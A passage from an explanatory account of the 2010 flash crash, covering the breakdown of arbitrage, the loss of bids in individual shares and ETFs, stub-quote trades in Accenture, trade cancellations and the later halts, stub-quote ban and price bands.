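Arbitrageurs carried the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges by buying the falling E-mini and selling SPY or the shares themselves. Suppose the E-mini traded at 1,100.00 while SPY traded at $110.20. One contract represented $55,000 in shares, and the 500 SPY units that matched it would sell for $55,100. An arbitrageur who bought the contract and sold the units made about $100, ignoring trading costs, interest and dividends. Each trade gave a futures seller a buyer and added the same amount of selling to the stock market.

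Large sellers rely on arbitrageurs to connect them with buyers in other markets. Say a fund wants to sell 1,000 E-minis. Buyers in Chicago want 300 near the current price, and buyers of SPY want the equivalent of another 700. Normally arbitrageurs buy the 700 in Chicago and sell SPY against them. If they stop, the fund has to sell all 1,000 to the other buyers in Chicago, and the last few hundred go for much less.

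Arbitrage normally keeps price gaps between markets small, so Menkveld and Yueshen examined those gaps for signs of such a breakdown. Menkveld writes in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that the gaps became unusually large seconds before prices plunged, both between the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 S&P 500 shares that crashed most. In 3M, for example, the price on the BATS exchange moved away from the price elsewhere just before the steepest part of the fall.

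Price gaps are indirect evidence because they can also open up when prices move so fast that some quotes are out of date, and Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". But it fits Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin's finding that SPY orders stopped responding to the E-mini for several minutes after the five-second pause. Such a breakdown would have hurt Waddell & Reed, because it was selling only in Chicago.

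### How buyers left single shares

The final official report describes two separate shortages of buyers, one in the E-mini and another in individual stocks from about 2:45. The timing of the most extreme trades supports this. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs' preliminary figures, the exchanges later cancelled 300 trades from before 2:45 but more than 9,000 from after 2:50, by which time the E-mini had been rising for over four minutes.

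Much of the buying interest in shares came from firms whose programs posted offers to buy and sell throughout the day. Many of these programs stopped automatically after a large price move, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. Staff considered whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much risk their firms already carried, and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades.

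Even a firm that was sure a share price was far too low had a reason not to bid, because the exchanges could cancel one side of a profitable trade and leave the firm with a loss. Suppose a firm bought 100 shares at $15 and sold them a minute later at $35, for a profit of $2,000. If the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, the firm would have sold 100 shares it didn't own. Buying them back at $40 would leave it with a loss of $500.

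Some firms resumed trading with lower bids and higher offers, while others left the market. Schapiro told Congress that certain market makers had a duty to keep trading in falling markets, but that many high-frequency firms had no such duty, and that those that left may have acted within the rules.

The staffs asked every exchange for data on trading between 2:00 and 3:00 by its ten largest suppliers of liquidity. As a group, these firms traded more shares through their own standing bids and offers than by accepting other traders', and they accounted for a larger part of volume after 2:40. These totals seem to contradict the account above, but they combine firms that stayed in the market with firms that left. They also count a bid at $20 the same as a bid at $40, and they can't be used to tell whether anyone was bidding for a particular share.

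Small investors' orders made the shortage worse. Brokerage firms normally fill many of these orders from their own accounts, but on May 6 many of the firms sent them to the exchanges instead, where they competed for the few remaining bids. In preliminary figures, off-exchange trades fell from 22.5% of all trades between 2:20 and 2:40 to 15.4% in the next 20 minutes. This drop is consistent with the rerouting, although the category also includes other kinds of off-exchange trading.

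Stop-loss orders added more selling. An investor with a stop-loss order set at $36 might have expected to get about $36 a share, but the order sold at whatever bid was left.

### Slow trading in New York and the dispute over Arca

Under its own rules, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) temporarily switched a share from automatic trading to a manual auction when the price moved far enough, so that the market maker responsible for that share could look for more buyers. Between 2:30 and 3:00, about 1,000 securities went into this slow mode for more than a second, up from just over 200 in the previous half hour.

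Critics argued that slow mode drove sell orders to other exchanges, which still traded automatically but had too few bids. Defenders replied that slow mode brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The critics were complaining about orders that went elsewhere, so the fact that the NYSE had no trades to cancel doesn't answer them. But nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades didn't trade on the NYSE at all, so slow mode could not have directly caused most of the extreme prices, though it may have hurt some NYSE shares.

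The other dispute concerned NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange where almost all ETFs had their main listing. US rules generally required an exchange to send an order to another exchange if that one had a better price. Under an exception called "self-help", an exchange could ignore another that repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Nasdaq invoked this exception against Arca at 2:37, and its sister exchange Nasdaq OMX BX did so a minute later. Arca said it had no system problems that justified this.

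Ignoring Arca may have cut some sellers off from the best bids for ETFs. But brokers and the remaining exchanges could still send orders directly to Arca, and no other exchange invoked the exception before the indices hit their lows.

Nasdaq accounted for 59.3% of cancelled trades but only 28.8% of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00, as one might expect if sell orders had become stuck there. However, Arca also had more than its share, with 23.6% of cancelled trades and 15.6% of all trades. Its order books had evidently run short of bids too, so better access to Arca would not have helped every seller.

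iShares, a large ETF provider, later called for standard rules on when exchanges could ignore one another, according to a news article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

### Stub quotes, Accenture and Procter & Gamble

A share worth $40 could trade at a penny because some market makers had to quote prices for both buying and selling even when they didn't want to trade. They could meet this requirement with a stub quote, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000. Nobody expected these quotes to trade, but they were still orders in the book and could be filled.

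Suppose an investor enters a market order to sell 400 shares when buyers are bidding for 100 shares at each of these prices:

| Bid | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $39.90 | 100 | $3,990 |
| $38.00 | 100 | $3,800 |
| $30.00 | 100 | $3,000 |
| $0.01 (stub quote) | 100 | $1 |

The investor receives $10,791, an average of $26.98 a share, and the last reported price is a penny. A limit order to sell at $38 or better would have sold 200 shares and left the other 200 unsold.

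The best-known case was Accenture, a consulting company. Its shares sold for $40 at 2:45 and $41 minutes later, according to Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* In between, the best bid on any exchange fell from about $30 at 2:47:47 to one cent at 2:47:54. The penny trades ended at 2:48:01. According to Fortune's *FAQ* (2010), there were 19 of them, each for 100 shares, and all but one went through the CBOE Stock Exchange. The sellers received $19 in total for shares worth about $76,000 at $40 each.

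In those same seconds, other investors were paying over $30 for Accenture, because buy orders were matched with ordinary offers while sell orders were matched with the one-cent bid. The shares therefore traded at a penny because the real bids had gone, not because investors had reassessed what the company was worth.

Many of the sales to stub quotes were short sales, in which the seller does not own the shares. Short sales made up about 70% of trades at five cents or less between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. They are unlikely to have been bets on a further fall, since a short sale at a penny can earn at most a penny per share. Some may have come from brokers that sold on an exchange before buying the shares from a customer.

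Some market orders to buy also used up the normal offers and reached stub quotes, at prices as high as about $100,000 a share. In the preliminary figures, trades at more than 90% above the 2:40 price totaled 267,772 shares and $456.9 million, an average of about $1,700 a share. The average for all shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 was $28.

Procter & Gamble, often mentioned alongside Accenture in accounts of the crash, never traded near a penny. Its lowest price was $39.37, at 2:47:15, about 36% below its price at 2:40. Schapiro found no unusual trading in the stock beforehand that could have set off the crash, although early reports had suggested that a huge order in it did. The stock also reached its low nearly two minutes after the E-mini did.

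### Why exchange-traded funds suffered most

Exchanges later cancelled trades in 227 of the 838 ETFs (27%), compared with 1.4% of all other securities. The problem was the price of the ETFs' units on the exchanges. The funds' sponsors told Schapiro that they had no significant trouble managing the funds, and at the close they could value their holdings as usual.

ETF market makers usually protect themselves by trading the fund's underlying shares or a related future. A market maker that buys units of a share fund, for example, can sell the shares the fund owns. When those shares had unreliable prices or became hard to sell, a market maker that bought the ETF took a risk it couldn't pass on.

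Bond funds provide some support for this explanation. ETFs that tracked bond indices generally avoided severe falls while stocks were in turmoil. None of PIMCO's ten ETFs, most of them bond funds, had any trades cancelled, while 21 of First Trust's 43 did.

The CFTC and SEC staffs also considered stop-loss orders from small investors, selling by large investors who used ETFs to leave the market quickly, and the loss of access to Arca. These explanations could all be true, and the preliminary data did not separate their effects.

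Schapiro pointed out that many of the securities with cancelled trades were thinly traded. But small size alone does not explain the ETF losses. Cancelled trades affected 16.3% of the smallest quarter of ETFs by assets, compared with 30.7% of the rest.

Even a broad fund could lose its buyers well into the recovery. The Vanguard Total Stock Market fund, which holds shares from across the US market, followed the market down and back up with only a small gap between bids and offers. Just before 2:55 its bids collapsed, and at 2:55:32, ten minutes after the E-mini had reached its low, its units traded for 15 cents.

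### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

About 2 billion shares, worth more than $56 billion, traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades from those 20 minutes at prices at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2:40.

In all, they cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, about 70% of which were ETFs. The shares in those trades would have been worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices. Schapiro's figure of 286 securities, given five days after the crash, was an early count.

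For a share that traded at $40 at 2:40, the cut-off for canceling a trade was $16, or 60% below that price. An investor who sold at $15 got the shares back, but one who sold at $17 did not. The exchanges usually set the limit at 10% to 20% when an error affected only one or a few securities. The higher limit on May 6 left more trades in place, which protected traders who had bought at low prices and already resold, but left losses with investors who had sold at steep discounts within the limit.

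About 87,000 trades took place at 10% to 60% below the 2:40 price. The sellers received $656 million for nearly 30 million shares. The staffs' groupings of these trades by size of loss imply that the same shares would have sold for $107 million to $210 million more at 2:40 prices. Some of that difference reflects the fall in the whole market, and the buyers gained whatever the sellers lost. An investor who sold Procter & Gamble at its low received about $22 a share less than the 2:40 price, and the trade was not canceled.

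### Trading halts, the stub-quote ban and price bands

The first new safeguard came within weeks. *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (Barr, 2010) reported on June 10 that the SEC would halt trading in individual stocks that fell 10% in five minutes. The halt starts only after the price has moved, so one large market order could still use up the bids before trading stopped.

Shares of the steelmaker Nucor also crashed that September. Part of an order returned to the CBOE Stock Exchange, where almost all of Accenture's penny trades had taken place, and used up every bid there down to a penny, according to Fortune's *Nucor's single stock flash crash* (2010). As in May, the "clearly erroneous" trades were canceled.

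In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on market makers' stub quotes, which took effect in December. Market makers had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best current price. For shares covered by the new halts, the limit was 8% during most of the day. A bid of one cent for a $40 share no longer satisfied their duty to quote. But the ban did not require them to buy large quantities, so a big market order could still push the price down sharply.

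On April 5, 2011, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, filed a plan to address that remaining problem with price bands. The plan, known as "limit up-limit down", prevents trades outside a moving range around a share's recent average price. When the bands came into use in 2013, the range for most large shares was 5% either way during the main part of the day. With an average price of $40, the market order in the table could have sold 200 shares at $39.90 and $38, but the bands would have blocked the trades at $30 and one cent. If prices stay at the edge of the band, trading pauses.

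The bands remain in force in 2026. An SEC notice describes a further amendment on overnight trading, which the exchanges submitted with a letter dated May 27, 2026. Under it, the exchanges would first collect and analyze data on overnight trades, then use the results to propose new overnight protections in a separate amendment.
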